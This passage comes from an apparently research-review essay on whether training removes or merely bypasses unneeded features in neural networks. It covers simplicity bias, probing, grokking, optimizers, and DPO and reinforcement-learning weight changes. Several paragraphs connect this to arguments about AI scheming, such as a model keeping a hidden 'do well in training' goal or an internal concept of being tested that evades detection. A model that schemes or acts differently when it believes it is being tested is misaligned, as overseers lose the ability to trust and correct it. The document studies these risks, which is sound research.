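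For text, the corresponding statistics are how often each token occurs and how often each pair of tokens occurs together. Belrose and colleagues generated nonsense text from these frequencies and tested the Pythia models on it. Pythia is a family of open language models with 14 million to 12 billion weights and copies saved throughout training. The loss on the nonsense text reached a low point between 64 and 256 training steps, then rose until about step 1,000, as the models began to predict structure that the text did not have. It later fell again, by which time the models could pick up the statistics of the text they were given, and the largest one predicted the end of a nonsense sequence better than its beginning.

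In the smaller models, the loss appeared to rise again near the end of training. The researchers speculate that more sophisticated features had displaced the simple ones, and that larger models have enough capacity to keep both. If they are right, training removed features it had built because the smaller models lacked capacity, and the effect would weaken as models grow. This is only a guess based on the loss, since they did not look for the lost features inside the models.

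Counting frequencies becomes impractical for larger groups of tokens. With a vocabulary of 10,000, there are a hundred million possible pairs and a trillion possible triples. In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by training language models that can relate only a limited number of tokens at a time. Their models square the activity between layers, which multiplies tokens together, so a model with *n* layers can relate up to 2^(*n*−1) + 1 tokens. The limit is 3 tokens for two layers, 9 for four and 33 for six.

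They trained these models on short children's stories, then used the models to rewrite stories token by token. The rewritten stories, which they call clones, resemble the originals only up to the chosen limit. A clone limited to three tokens contains the line "He was very hungry lion the with not could play the ball". The researchers then trained an ordinary four-layer transformer to fill in missing words in the real stories and tested it on the clones throughout training.

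For about the first 6,000 steps, the loss fell equally on all the clones, so whatever the transformer had learned by then was present even in the simplest clone. After 10,000 steps, the loss improved very little on the three-token clone, but it kept improving until about step 30,000 on the nine-token clone and was still improving at step 100,000 on the 33-token clone. A small model that predicts the next word went through the same sequence, with its loss levelling off on the simpler clones within 500 steps. The loss on the simple clones mostly levelled off instead of rising again, so the transformer seems to have learned complex patterns without losing much of what it had learned about simple ones. Rende and colleagues warn that their sampling method may have left some unwanted correlations in the clones.

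### When a complex rule is worth its cost

If networks turn to complex patterns eventually, it would be useful to know when. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a problem of sending a message. The sender and the receiver both have the inputs, and the sender has to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. The sender can first describe a rule *p* and then send only what is needed to correct its predictions. The total is

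*L*(*p*) + Σ −log₂ *p*(*y*|*x*)

where *L*(*p*) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule and the sum runs over the training examples. A rule that gives the correct label a probability of 1/2 costs one further bit for that label, and a rule that is certain and correct costs none.

Suppose a shortcut takes 10 bits to describe and another 0.3 bits to encode each label, while a fuller rule takes 200 bits to describe and 0.05 bits per label. For *N* examples, the totals are 10 + 0.3*N* and 200 + 0.05*N* bits. With 100 examples, the shortcut needs 40 bits and the fuller rule needs 205. With 5,000 examples, the shortcut needs 1,510 bits and the fuller rule needs 450. Both need 238 bits at 760 examples, so an ideal compressor would use the shortcut for fewer examples than that and the fuller rule for more.

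To apply this to real networks, Marty and colleagues had to measure *L*(*p*). They trained networks on larger and larger sets of data in which only one feature was informative, and added up how much worse the predictions were along the way than at the end. If a network's excess loss is half a bit per label for the first 100 examples and zero after that, *L*(*p*) is 50 bits. A rule is simple in this sense if the network can learn it from few examples, which differs from all four measures in the opening section.

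In the main test, a network had to say whether a handwritten digit was at least 5. The digit's shape always gave the right answer, and its colour gave it three times out of four. The networks used colour when they had little data and switched to shape when they had more. In another version, the researchers changed 15% of the labels at random, so that shape matched the label only 85% of the time. Colour was useless by itself, but colour combined with a watermark at the edge of the picture always matched the label. To use this combination, a network had to memorise which of two groups each of 100 watermark patterns belonged to. The networks used shape with medium amounts of data and switched to the combination of colour and watermark when they had enough.

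The researchers repeated this with noisier features and with more or fewer watermarks. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. Making colour less reliable made the networks switch to shape earlier, and adding watermark patterns made them switch to watermarks later. The networks switched gradually, using both features for a while, whereas an ideal compressor would switch all at once.

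The agreement is good, but both sides of the comparison come from training the same kind of small network on the same kind of picture. It shows that the speed at which a network learns each feature separately predicts which one it will use when both are available, but it doesn't give a way to work out from an abstraction's definition how hard it is to learn. The researchers also trained a new network for each amount of data, so the switch from colour to shape is a difference between networks, and no single network had to give up a rule it had already learned.

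The account implies that, with enough data, a preference for simplicity won't keep out an unwelcome abstraction, even a complex one that helps only slightly. Olmo 3 was pretrained on 5.93 trillion tokens, so an abstraction that takes 10,000 bits to describe saves more than that in total if it saves two billionths of a bit per token. Real networks aren't ideal compressors, and they have limited capacity and training time, but concepts such as lying or being examined must save far more per token in predicting human writing. An abstraction that saves nothing is never worth learning, however much data there is.

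Marty and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model has already learned some of the information that a complex rule requires, so it can adopt the rule after fewer new examples. In the worked example, if pretraining had reduced the information still needed for the fuller rule from 200 bits to 30, the model would switch to that rule at 80 examples instead of 760. Even a short feedback phase could therefore be long enough for a model to adopt a complex rule.

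### Adam and Muon

Most of the theory of simplicity bias, and much of the older experimental work, concerns plain gradient descent or SGD. Language model developers use other optimizers, usually a form of Adam and, more recently, sometimes Muon. Both change the size of training steps in different directions, and this affects which rule a network learns.

Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, compared Adam with gradient descent on artificial data in which a straight boundary separates two classes fairly well and a bent one separates them better. They proved, for a two-layer network under simplifying assumptions, that gradient descent learns the straight boundary while a simplified Adam without momentum learns a bent one. This version of Adam uses the sign of each weight's gradient and ignores its size, which lets a weakly useful feature grow alongside a strong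 one.

They also trained networks on data with an easy feature that was unreliable, or that they later reversed, and a harder feature that could be trusted:

| Test | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits with a coloured patch; accuracy after swapping the colours | 66.6% | 86% |
| Digit above a photograph, where the digit matches the label 95% of the time; accuracy on the worst group | 0.81% | 14.17% |
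| The same networks and pictures, after retraining only the last layer | 71.04% | 84.66% |
| Artificial yes-or-no features, with one easy feature and a rule combining eight inputs; test accuracy | 89.58% | 97.87% |

The digit-and-photograph test is a harder version of the one Shah and colleagues used, and the correct answer now depends on the photograph. The worst group consists of pictures in which the digit and the photograph indicate different answers, so a network that always goes by the digit scores zero on it. Adam weakened the bias a good deal, but networks trained with it still got about six in seven of these pictures wrong. Adam also did better than SGD on the worst groups in four standard benchmarks, two with photographs and two with text.

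The retrained networks show that a network's answers are a poor guide to the information in its layers. The SGD-trained network got nearly every picture in the worst group wrong. When the researchers refitted only its last layer, on data in which the digit was no longer a useful guide, it got 71% of them right. Its earlier layers must therefore have carried information about the photographs that its original answers hardly reflected. In the test with artificial features, however, the shortcut was harder to read from the layers of the Adam-trained network than from those of the SGD-trained network (a correlation of 0.36 against 0.78).

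Muon goes further than Adam in evening out the steps. It treats the update to each weight matrix as a combination of patterns of different strengths and rescales them all to about the same strength. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, analysed a simplified version in linear networks. Gradient descent learns the strongest pattern first, but under the simplified Muon all patterns grow together at the same speed, and one with singular value *s* takes time proportional to √*s* to learn. With singular values of 3 and 1, the network finishes learning the weaker pattern first, in just under 60% of the time the stronger one takes.

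Learning everything at once is fast, but it can prevent a network from finding what different tasks have in common. In one experiment, a small transformer learned to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of +1, +2, +3, −1 and −3. The researchers then tested it on steps of −2. After training with SGD, it handled these almost as well as steps of +2, but after training with Muon it did badly. In another experiment, a network with seven input sources and seven output channels learned the same four-item task on 14 of the 49 possible pairings. Networks trained with SGD and with the simplified Muon both fitted their training data perfectly, but only the one trained with SGD also got the remaining pairings right.

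The shared layer in the SGD-trained network had a rank of about four, matching the four items in the task, while the other network's shared layer had a much higher rank than the task required. This qualifies step 2 again, because the optimizer can leave a network with more internal structure than its task needs. Here, a bias towards simplicity also produced the abstraction rather than working against it, because one rule for every pairing is simpler than fourteen separate ones. These networks are tiny, and Dragutinović and colleagues did not test whether large language models behave the same way.

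### Whether a stronger bias helps

Vasudeva and colleagues found that Adam handled misleading shortcuts better than SGD, but this depends on the data. Dragutinović and colleagues trained an image classifier on handwritten digits, adding to each picture one lit pixel whose position indicated the digit. When they moved the pixel to a different digit's position, the SGD-trained network classified mostly by the handwriting and the Muon-trained network mostly by the pixel. At its best point in training, SGD also beat Adam on this task. As they made the pixel brighter, SGD lost its advantage to Muon.

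The lit pixel is about as simple as a feature can be, measured by the number of straight cuts needed, and its brightness doesn't change that. Yet SGD favoured the handwriting as long as the pixel was fairly dim. The result depended on how strong a signal each feature gave at the start, which a definition of simplicity based on the finished rule leaves out. So a prediction about which of two rules SGD will learn can be wrong even when everyone agrees on which rule is shorter.

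Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, studied CLIP models, which are large models pretrained on captioned pictures. They adjusted internal components to make the models' functions smoother or rougher, and measured simplicity by how strongly the output responds to coarse patterns in a picture compared with fine ones. For one model, smoothing raised this ratio from 1.59 to 2.42, but an older measure, based on the total change in output between one picture and another, stayed at 0.31 or 0.32 throughout.

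After further training on specific tasks, models with a stronger bias were better at handling unfamiliar kinds of pictures and resisting attacks designed for other models, while models with a weaker bias were better at resisting attacks designed for them. This agrees only partly with Shah and colleagues, who connected simplicity bias with all three kinds of failure. The disagreement may come from different definitions, since preferring coarse patterns is not the same as relying on a single easy feature. Chang and colleagues conclude that the best strength for the bias depends on the task.

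## Experiments that look inside networks for features the task does not need

Researchers test step 2, the claim that a network with a simple function has simple internals, by probing networks for features the task does not need, preferably both before and after training. They have mostly done this in small networks that start from random weights. Training usually makes unneeded features harder to read but rarely makes them unreadable. Some structures disappear almost completely, usually under conditions much harsher than those of feedback-based training.

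### Shape, texture and colour

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, made pictures that each showed one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. The three properties were unrelated, so the colour didn't help to predict the shape. They trained two standard image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to name one property, with seven possible answers. Then they froze each network and trained linear probes on its upper layers to read all three properties. They ran the same kind of probe on untrained networks with random weights. In a second dataset, a large letter was made of small copies of another letter, so the large letter served as the shape and the small one as the texture.

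The untrained networks already carried a lot of information, because random weights transform a picture in a way that leaves much of its information recoverable. A probe on AlexNet's last convolutional layer identified colour perfectly, compared with 14.3% for guessing. With the letters, probes on the same layer identified shape and texture more than 60% of the time, and probes on ResNet-50 did so about 25% of the time, compared with 4.3% for guessing.

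Training made the property that a network had to name easier to read with a probe, unless it was already perfectly readable. The other properties became harder to read in both architectures, though the probes still did better than chance. This supports a weak form of step 2, in which a network trained on a simple task carries less information about everything else.

The researchers also made datasets in which two properties predicted the label equally well. After training, one was always much easier to read than the other. The networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture, the same order as how easily probes could read these properties before training. In parts of AlexNet, the losing property became even less readable than in the untrained network, although it predicted the label perfectly. When colour matched the label only half the time, the network suppressed it about as much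 as when it matched by chance. When colour matched 90% of the time, it became slightly more readable than before training.

A further experiment distinguished features that a network loses from features it never builds. The inputs were rows of 32 zeros and ones containing an easy feature, which a single layer can extract, and a hard one, which requires checking whether two inputs differ. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time. When the easy one matched it only 80% of the time, the network still relied on the easy one, and probes could not reliably read the hard one. A more flexible probe did little better. Probes could read a single raw input with about 80% accuracy, even if it belonged to a useless feature, so the network had kept individual inputs without combining them. An untrained network doesn't represent the hard feature either, which shows that the trained network never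 acquired it rather than losing it.

The easy feature is a better example of a network losing a feature. When the easy feature matched the label only 65% of the time, it became more readable early in training, while the network was relying on it. As the network learned the more reliable hard feature, the easy one became less readable and the network used it less, though both its readability and its use stayed above chance.

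These results contradict the idea that training leaves unneeded features alone. They are weaker evidence for step 3, because most of the suppressed features were by-products of random weights and no earlier training had made them useful. Hermann and Lampinen did not isolate the cause of the suppression. Crowding may have contributed, since they narrowed AlexNet's later layers to 29 units each for the main task. They also used a learning rate of 3 × 10^−4, which is 300 times the rate in the reinforcement learning recipe described earlier.

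Networks trained on ordinary photographs tend to classify by texture, so they may call a cat with an elephant's skin an elephant, but they still retain much information about shape. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that probes on AlexNet's convolutional layers could identify shape 77.9% of the time and texture 65.6%. In ResNet-50, the figures were 66.2% for shape and 80.9% for texture. The probes identified shape less accurately in the last layers, which produce the answer.

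### Strong and weak representations

Even features that a network needs can differ greatly in how much of its activity they account for. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to report several features at once, each through its own output. In the simplest case, the easy feature was the value of one input and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The trained network reported both perfectly on new examples.

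For each feature, the researchers measured what share of the variation in the network's activity they could predict from that feature alone. Suppose one unit's activity is +3 or −3 depending on the easy feature, and another's is +1 or −1 depending on the hard one. The variances are 9 and 1, so the easy feature accounts for 90% of the variation and the hard one for 10%, even though a probe could read both without error.

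In the trained networks, the easy feature took up far more of the activity than the hard one. Its share kept growing long after the network had fully learned it, especially while the network was learning the hard feature. Training on the hard feature first reduced the difference but didn't eliminate it. Features present in only 10% of the examples also took up less of the activity than equally difficult features present in half of them, even though the network's outputs were perfectly accurate for both.

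The bias has exceptions. ResNets trained to report colour, texture and shape represented shape most strongly, although they learned it last. Networks trained to convergence with Adam and a moderate amount of dropout, which switches off random units during training, slightly favoured hard features. Transformers generally represented simpler features more strongly near their output, but in some tasks a structural feature, such as how deeply brackets were nested, dominated an earlier part of the network.

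A weakly represented feature can still control the output completely. When Lampinen and colleagues shifted a network's activity along the direction for the hard feature, they could reverse every answer about that feature without changing any answer about the easy one. Reversing the answers about the easy feature took a larger shift. But when they kept only the two strongest patterns in the network's activity, its answers were all correct for the easy feature and no better than chance for the hard one. Doing better than chance on the hard feature took at least four patterns. A researcher who looked only at the strongest patterns would conclude that the network was much simpler than it was. The features at issue in arguments about scheming are probably complex and may be active only rarely, so they are the kind that a researcher would be most likely to miss this way.

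### What a probe can and cannot show

A successful probe doesn't show that a network uses a feature. It doesn't show that training put the feature there either, because probes also work on random networks. Researchers therefore need to compare the result with one from the untrained network.

The probe may also measure something other than the feature it is named after. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) gives a simple example. Let *T* be 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and *N* be 1 if it praises the food, with each 0 otherwise. One probe outputs *T* and another outputs *T* + 0.5*N*. The second probe gives reviews that praise the service at least 1 and all others at most 0.5, so both probes separate the reviews perfectly. But the second probe's score changes when an edit adds or removes only the praise for the food.

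Real probes behave like this when their training data mix two properties. Klein trained probes on two language models to tell biographies of surgeons from those of nurses, using data in which gender matched occupation 90% of the time. For one of the models, 65 probes were statistically equivalent to the best in accuracy. Changing only the gender of the person described shifted their scores by 9% to 42% of the average gap between surgeons and nurses. The same change caused little net shift in probes trained on data where gender and occupation were unrelated. A probe for "this is a test" could similarly measure formal wording, and if its readings fell after further training, the model might have lost its representation of either tests or formal wording.

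A probe's failure to find a feature is also hard to interpret. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the units' activity, so it misses features that the units encode nonlinearly. More flexible probes can find more features, but they can also compute a feature that the network itself does not, using simpler information in the units' activity. Knowing which part of the network produced a feature therefore helps to show that training has removed it.

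### When a general rule replaces memorized answers

Grokking is the best-understood case of real removal. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible problems. It soon answered all of these correctly but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen problems rose to nearly 100%.

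The researchers worked out the general rule from the weights. The network turns each number *a* into an angle, 2π*ka*/113, for a few whole numbers *k*. It then combines the angles for the two numbers *a* and *b*, and scores each possible answer *c* by

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct. One value of *k* isn't enough. With *k* = 14, an answer that is off by 8 still scores 0.998, but with *k* = 35 the same answer scores −0.99. The network used five values (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up the scores.

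Because Nanda and colleagues knew the rule, they could measure it separately from the memorized answers. They removed the five frequencies to see how well the network did without the rule, and removed everything else to see how well the rule did alone. Training went through three phases. The network first memorized the answers, then gradually built the general rule while its accuracy on unseen problems stayed low, and finally lost most of the memorized answers. Accuracy on unseen problems rose suddenly in this last phase, which they call cleanup, because the memorized answers had been interfering with the rule.

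*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the same three phases in networks that learn a wider class of mathematical operations. In one run, memorization lasted about 2,000 passes, and the network finished building the general rule around pass 87,000. The sum of the squared weights peaked at the end of memorization and then fell, as expected if weight decay was favouring a solution with smaller weights.

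*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) develops this explanation. A circuit is a mechanism inside the network that produces answers, and it is efficient if it gives confident answers with small weights. Once every training answer is correct, greater confidence still lowers the loss, while weight decay penalizes larger weights. A network with both a memorizing circuit and a general one can therefore reduce the sum of the loss and the weight penalty by strengthening the more efficient circuit and weakening the other. The memorizing circuit becomes less efficient with every example added, while the general circuit handles new examples without needing larger weights. The general circuit is therefore the more efficient of the two only above some critical number of examples.

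Varma and colleagues show in a simplified model that the less efficient circuit may either vanish or only shrink. Suppose memorizing takes four times as much squared weight as the general rule to reach the same confidence, and the two circuits' strengths *m* and *g* must add up to 1. If a circuit's strength is proportional to the size of its weights, the penalty on squared weights is *g*² + 4*m*², which is lowest when *m* = 0.2, so a fifth of the answer still comes from memory. If strength grows with the square of the weights, as when two layers grow together, the penalty is *g* + 4*m*, which is lowest when *m* = 0, so the memorizing circuit disappears.

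The theory predicted two effects that nobody had reported. The first was that a network trained on close to the critical number of examples should end up with a mixture of the two circuits, and one such network levelled off at 83% accuracy on unseen problems. The second, which Varma and colleagues call ungrokking, is closer to step 3. They took a network that had learned the general rule and continued training it on a much smaller set of examples. It went back to memorizing, and its accuracy on unseen problems collapsed. The network lost a correct and useful abstraction because, on the smaller set, the abstraction was less efficient than memorizing.

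Weight decay drives this process. Nanda and colleagues found no grokking without regularization (a penalty or restriction that discourages complicated solutions), and *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition* (2024) found that weak decay delayed it. Other researchers argue that instabilities in the optimizer can produce grokking without explicit regularization. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, experimenters can also cause or prevent grokking by changing the size of the initial weights. Varma and colleagues predict that the strength of the decay affects how long the change takes but not which circuit the network ends up using.

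These results are hard to apply to feedback-based training because weight decay acts much more slowly there. At the settings Nanda and colleagues used, decay shrinks an unused weight to 37% of its size in 1,000 steps. The same shrinkage would take 100 million steps in the reinforcement learning recipe described earlier. Grokking replaces one mechanism with a more efficient one that does the same job, which resembles Carlsmith's suggestion that training might fix "do well in training" in place and drop the goal that led to it. The experiments show that such a replacement can happen, but they give little reason to expect it at the decay rates typical of post-training.

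In-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, can also appear during training and later vanish. Aaditya Singh and colleagues observed this in 2023 in small transformers trained without weight decay. The models switched to a strategy that relied more on information stored in their weights. In 2025 the group reported that the two strategies shared some circuitry, so part of the circuitry for in-context learning remained after the ability was gone.

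### A feature that gets in the way

Factors other than weight decay can also remove a feature. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) tested the effect of crowding in a network small enough for them to trace every feature. The network is trained to reproduce 16 input features after passing them through four hidden units. Each feature is present 10% of the time, independently of the others. In the main tests, the researchers made two of the features, A and B, push the hidden units in exactly opposite directions.

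They first trained the network to stop outputting B while holding fixed the weights that carry the inputs into the hidden units. The output for B almost stopped responding, and its AUC for detecting B fell to about 0.5, which is chance. In many of these networks, B still affected the score behind the output, but a threshold hid the effect. Resetting one number, the output's bias, to its earlier value brought the AUC back to about 0.82.

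Next they let the input weights change, using Adam with no weight decay, and trained for another 5,000 steps in three different ways:

| Further training | Size of B's input weights | AUC of a linear probe for B | AUC of a flexible probe for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2000 | 0.867 | 0.931 |
| On the other 15 outputs, with B sometimes present | 0.0025 | 0.508 | 0.718 |
| On the other 15 outputs, with B always absent | 0.2000 | 0.702 | 0.927 |
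| On B's output only | 0.1756 | 0.882 | 0.944 |

Training on the other outputs shrank B's input weights by a factor of 80, although the loss did not include B's own output. B had been interfering with the reconstruction of the other features, and shrinking its weights reduced that interference. When B never appeared in the inputs, it caused no interference and its input weights did not change. The linear probe still got worse in that case, presumably because the other features had moved.

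Samanta and colleagues prove a more general form of the earlier calculation about overlapping features, for a simplified case in which the rest of the network stays fixed. If **v** is the direction in which B pushes the hidden units, the average error on the other outputs is

*L*(**v**) = *L*(0) + (σ²/*n*) · **v**ᵀ*H***v**

where σ² is the variance of B, *n* is the number of outputs used in the average and *H* measures how strongly the outputs react to each direction. Gradient descent shrinks any part of **v** that disturbs them. A part that they don't react to stays as it was.

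This is good evidence for a limited form of step 3, in which crowding removes unneeded abstractions that are active during training. The removal was incomplete, since the flexible probe could still detect B at 0.718, but the remaining trace was faint. Adding noise equal to 10% of the original hidden activity lowered the probe's score to 0.506. The network was also extremely crowded, with four features per hidden unit, and its learning rate was a thousand times that of the reinforcement learning recipe. Samanta and colleagues do not claim that language models behave the same way.

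### Structures that stay

The grokked network kept some structure it did not seem to need. Nanda and colleagues found six strong frequencies in the layer that encodes the numbers, but later layers made significant use of only five. Weight decay would have shrunk a weight with no gradient to almost zero over 40,000 steps, so some gradient must have maintained the sixth frequency, perhaps because it had a minor use that the analysis missed. The memorized answers also left traces, since removing everything except the five main frequencies slightly improved performance.

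Networks may retain irrelevant information even when their designers try to exclude it. Concept bottleneck models are supposed to predict from a list of concepts that people have named, such as the colour of a bird's wing. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) found that some of these models could keep more irrelevant information than ordinary networks. Only a design that explicitly penalized such information removed it consistently.

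A network can also ignore information without discarding it, by encoding it at right angles to the information it uses. Jaffe, Santiago-Reyes and colleagues (2024), in *An image-computable model of speeded decision-making*, fitted 75 networks to the choices and reaction times of people playing a game in which they had to report which way the central bird in a group was facing and ignore the birds around it. The researchers found evidence that the networks separated relevant from irrelevant information this way. The surrounding birds still mattered to the networks, though, because they slowed the players down and the networks had to reproduce that effect.

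Redundancy also lets structures persist, as in the language models mentioned earlier that recovered from losing up to half of their deeper layers. In the small language model GPT-2, Kevin Wang and colleagues (2022) found backup attention heads that take over when researchers switch off the heads that normally do a particular job. These backups may be useful, because GPT-2's developers trained it with dropout, which makes spare parts valuable. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) reports that after researchers extracted the parts of a network's activity specific to each of two tasks, the remainder still held shared or redundant information about both.

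Redundancy makes it harder to define an unneeded abstraction. If a network has ten copies of a shape detector, removing any one may not affect the loss, so each copy looks unneeded, even though removing all ten would ruin the network. To test whether a network needs an abstraction, a researcher has to remove every copy or check whether the remaining copies compensate.

Kumar and colleagues (2025) pose the most direct challenge to step 2. They compared networks that draw a picture by calculating a colour for each point. People had evolved some of these networks on a website by repeatedly choosing variants they liked, and the researchers used SGD to train others to reproduce the finished pictures. Changing a weight in an evolved network could alter a meaningful part of the picture, for example by opening a skull's mouth. Similar changes in the trained networks tended to distort the picture,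 and information about a single part was scattered across many units. The two kinds of network computed almost the same function but had very different internals, because they had arrived at it in different ways. Each network was tiny and drew only one picture, so the contrast may be weaker in networks that learn from varied data.

### Whether networks compress away what they don't need

Researchers also disagree about the broader question of whether training routinely discards irrelevant information. In 2017, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby estimated how much information each layer of a small network carries about the input and about the label. They reported that networks first learn to predict the labels, then discard information about the input over a longer phase. If this were true of networks in general, it would strongly support step 3, because networks would keep discarding information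 after they had learned their task.

Andrew Saxe and colleagues (2019) disputed this. They found that the second phase depended largely on the type of unit. Networks of tanh units showed it, while networks of ReLUs generally didn't, and networks could generalize well without it. They did find that networks compress information about task-irrelevant inputs, but while learning the task rather than in a separate phase afterwards. The partial suppression that Hermann and Lampinen measured fits this account fairly well.

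Whether a network has removed a feature can depend on how small a difference in its activations counts as information. Suppose a unit outputs 0.50001 for red shapes and 0.50002 for blue ones. The colour is in principle fully recoverable, but a researcher who rounds to two decimal places will conclude that it has gone. The same ambiguity appeared in the experiment by Samanta and colleagues, where a flexible probe could detect feature B until they added a little noise. For safety, the relevant question is whether later layers, or later training, could use what is left.

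In *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026) suggest why complexity might rise and then fall. They study a task in which the answer is the product of *k* particular inputs out of *D*, each +1 or −1, and the network has to learn which inputs matter. After learning this, it needs only about *k* distinct internal signals. Before that, it needs enough different signals for the right combination to show up in the gradient. They estimate that the number of distinct signals *R* times the number of examples *N* has to be roughly *D*^(*k*−1), ignoring constants and logarithms, so a network with fewer signals needs more examples. For three inputs out of eleven, *D*^(*k*−1) is 121.

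In experiments with *k* = 3 and up to 11 inputs, some networks became more complex before they settled on a solution. Others succeeded with little or no temporary increase in complexity, particularly when they started with small weights. This is consistent with the theory, in which a network can make up for a less varied representation by training for longer. The analysis covers only shallow networks. It explains why extra structure can help a network find a solution, but it does not imply that training must remove that structure afterwards.

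## Measurements of what fine-tuning and feedback change inside language models

If step 3 is right, a language model should lose the abstractions that earned no reward during post-training. Its behaviour can't show whether this has happened. When a model stops doing something, training may have deleted the machinery for it, or may have bypassed machinery that is still there. If the machinery has only been bypassed, an unusual prompt, a small edit to the weights or a little more training could bring the ability back. Most measurements so far point to bypassing. Post-training does damage some abilities, but researchers have seldom checked whether they can be recovered.

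### A thin layer over an old skill

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied small transformers whose skills they knew exactly. In the main experiment, they trained a transformer to count how often certain letters, mostly *a*, occur in a string, then fine-tuned it to count *b* instead. In some versions, every fine-tuning string contained exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the network could succeed by still counting *a*s and adding one. They call such an addition to an existing skill a wrapper.

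During fine-tuning, networks with little earlier training on counting *b* soon did badly at counting *a*, as if they had lost the skill. But removing only 5 to 15 units made them better at counting *a* again, and worse at counting *b*. A linear probe could still read the number of *a*s from the middle layers. The probe became less accurate only in networks that had little earlier training on counting *b* and were fine-tuned at a tenth of the average pretraining learning rate, rather than a hundredth. This is consistent with the idea that the forces that remove structure are weaker at lower learning rates.

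They also retrained the networks on the original task, which they call reverse fine-tuning. After 10,000 steps of learning to count *b*, networks that had already practised counting *b* in pretraining relearned to count *a* within 100 to 1,000 steps. Those with little such practice needed about 3,000. A comparison network that had learned to count only *b* needed 4,500, and succeeded only at the higher learning rate. Fast relearning is evidence that the old skill survived only if a network without that skill learns more slowly, so the evidence is strong for the first group and more modest for the second.

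A further test used small language models that write children's stories. The models first learned to include features such as plot twists on request, and the researchers then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. At the lower learning rate, none of three fine-tuning methods removed much of the information about twists that a probe could read, and the higher rate removed only somewhat more. Under one method, the share of stories with a twist fell to 12%, the same as for a model that had never seen twists in pretraining. After 30 steps of retraining, the share was 56% or 44% in two versions of the fine-tuned model, compared with 31% for the model that had never seen them. After 300 steps it was 69% or 81%, compared with 44%. (Nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from very few stories. The loss told the same story more firmly, falling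 within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the comparison models never reached.)

All of this work used supervised fine-tuning on tiny models. Other researchers had to test whether feedback on a pretrained language model works the same way.

### How DPO makes a model less toxic

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to make GPT-2 medium, an early language model with 24 layers, produce less toxic text. They first trained a linear probe that recognised toxic comments with 94% accuracy, then searched the model for units whose outgoing weights point in the same direction as the probe. When active, these units make swear words and insults more likely. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the model's average toxicity score was 0.453. Subtracting the outgoing weights of one of these units from the activity in the last layer lowered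 the score to 0.305.

DPO lowered it to 0.208, with little loss in the model's ability to predict ordinary text. But the weights hardly changed. Every set of weights, including those of the toxic units, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its values before DPO. The toxic units were less active because earlier layers passed them slightly different signals.

Such a small change could have this effect because an inactive unit in GPT-2 outputs a slightly negative number instead of exactly zero, so it still adds a small multiple of its outgoing weights to the model's activity. DPO changed the outgoing weights of many inactive units. Each change was negligible, but together they shifted the activity out of the region that activates the toxic units.

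To show that the toxic units still worked, Lee and colleagues multiplied the incoming weights of seven of them by ten, so that they responded more strongly. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, slightly above its value before DPO. They conclude that DPO bypassed the ability to write toxic text rather than removing it. The edit shows that these units could still promote toxic words, but it is weaker evidence that DPO worked by quieting them, since boosting a toxic unit tenfold would probably make almost any model more toxic.

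This second claim turned out to be mostly wrong. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, repeated the experiment on GPT-2 medium and three newer models, the largest with 8 billion weights. In each original model, they set the activity of the 256 most toxic units to the average level those units had after DPO. If DPO worked by quieting these units, this should have reproduced most of its effect. In GPT-2, DPO had lowered toxicity from 0.545 to 0.210 (on a different scale from Lee's), while changing the 256 units alone lowered it only to 0.465, or 24% of the effect. In the other three models, the share was between 2.5% and 16.5%.

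The rest came from small changes in activity throughout the model. After DPO, slightly more than half of all units pushed less towards toxicity and the others pushed more, so the total push towards toxicity fell slightly. Yang and colleagues sorted the units that pushed less into four groups, according to whether their outgoing weights point towards or away from toxicity and whether their activity was positive or negative before DPO. Changing all four groups together had a larger effect than DPO in two of the models and a somewhat smaller effect in the other two.

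The correction changes where the bypass is, but the evidence for a bypass still holds. In all four models, the outgoing weights before and after DPO had a cosine similarity of 0.99. If anything, an effect spread over so many units is further from step 3, because training has not taken apart any toxic component. The spread also makes the original ability harder to remove deliberately, since nobody can identify a few units to delete.

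### How many weights reinforcement learning changes

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after a wider range of feedback-based training than DPO on toxic text. They counted a weight as unchanged if it differed by no more than 0.00001. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights were unchanged. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a large reasoning model trained for more than 8,000 steps, the figure was 86.0%. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

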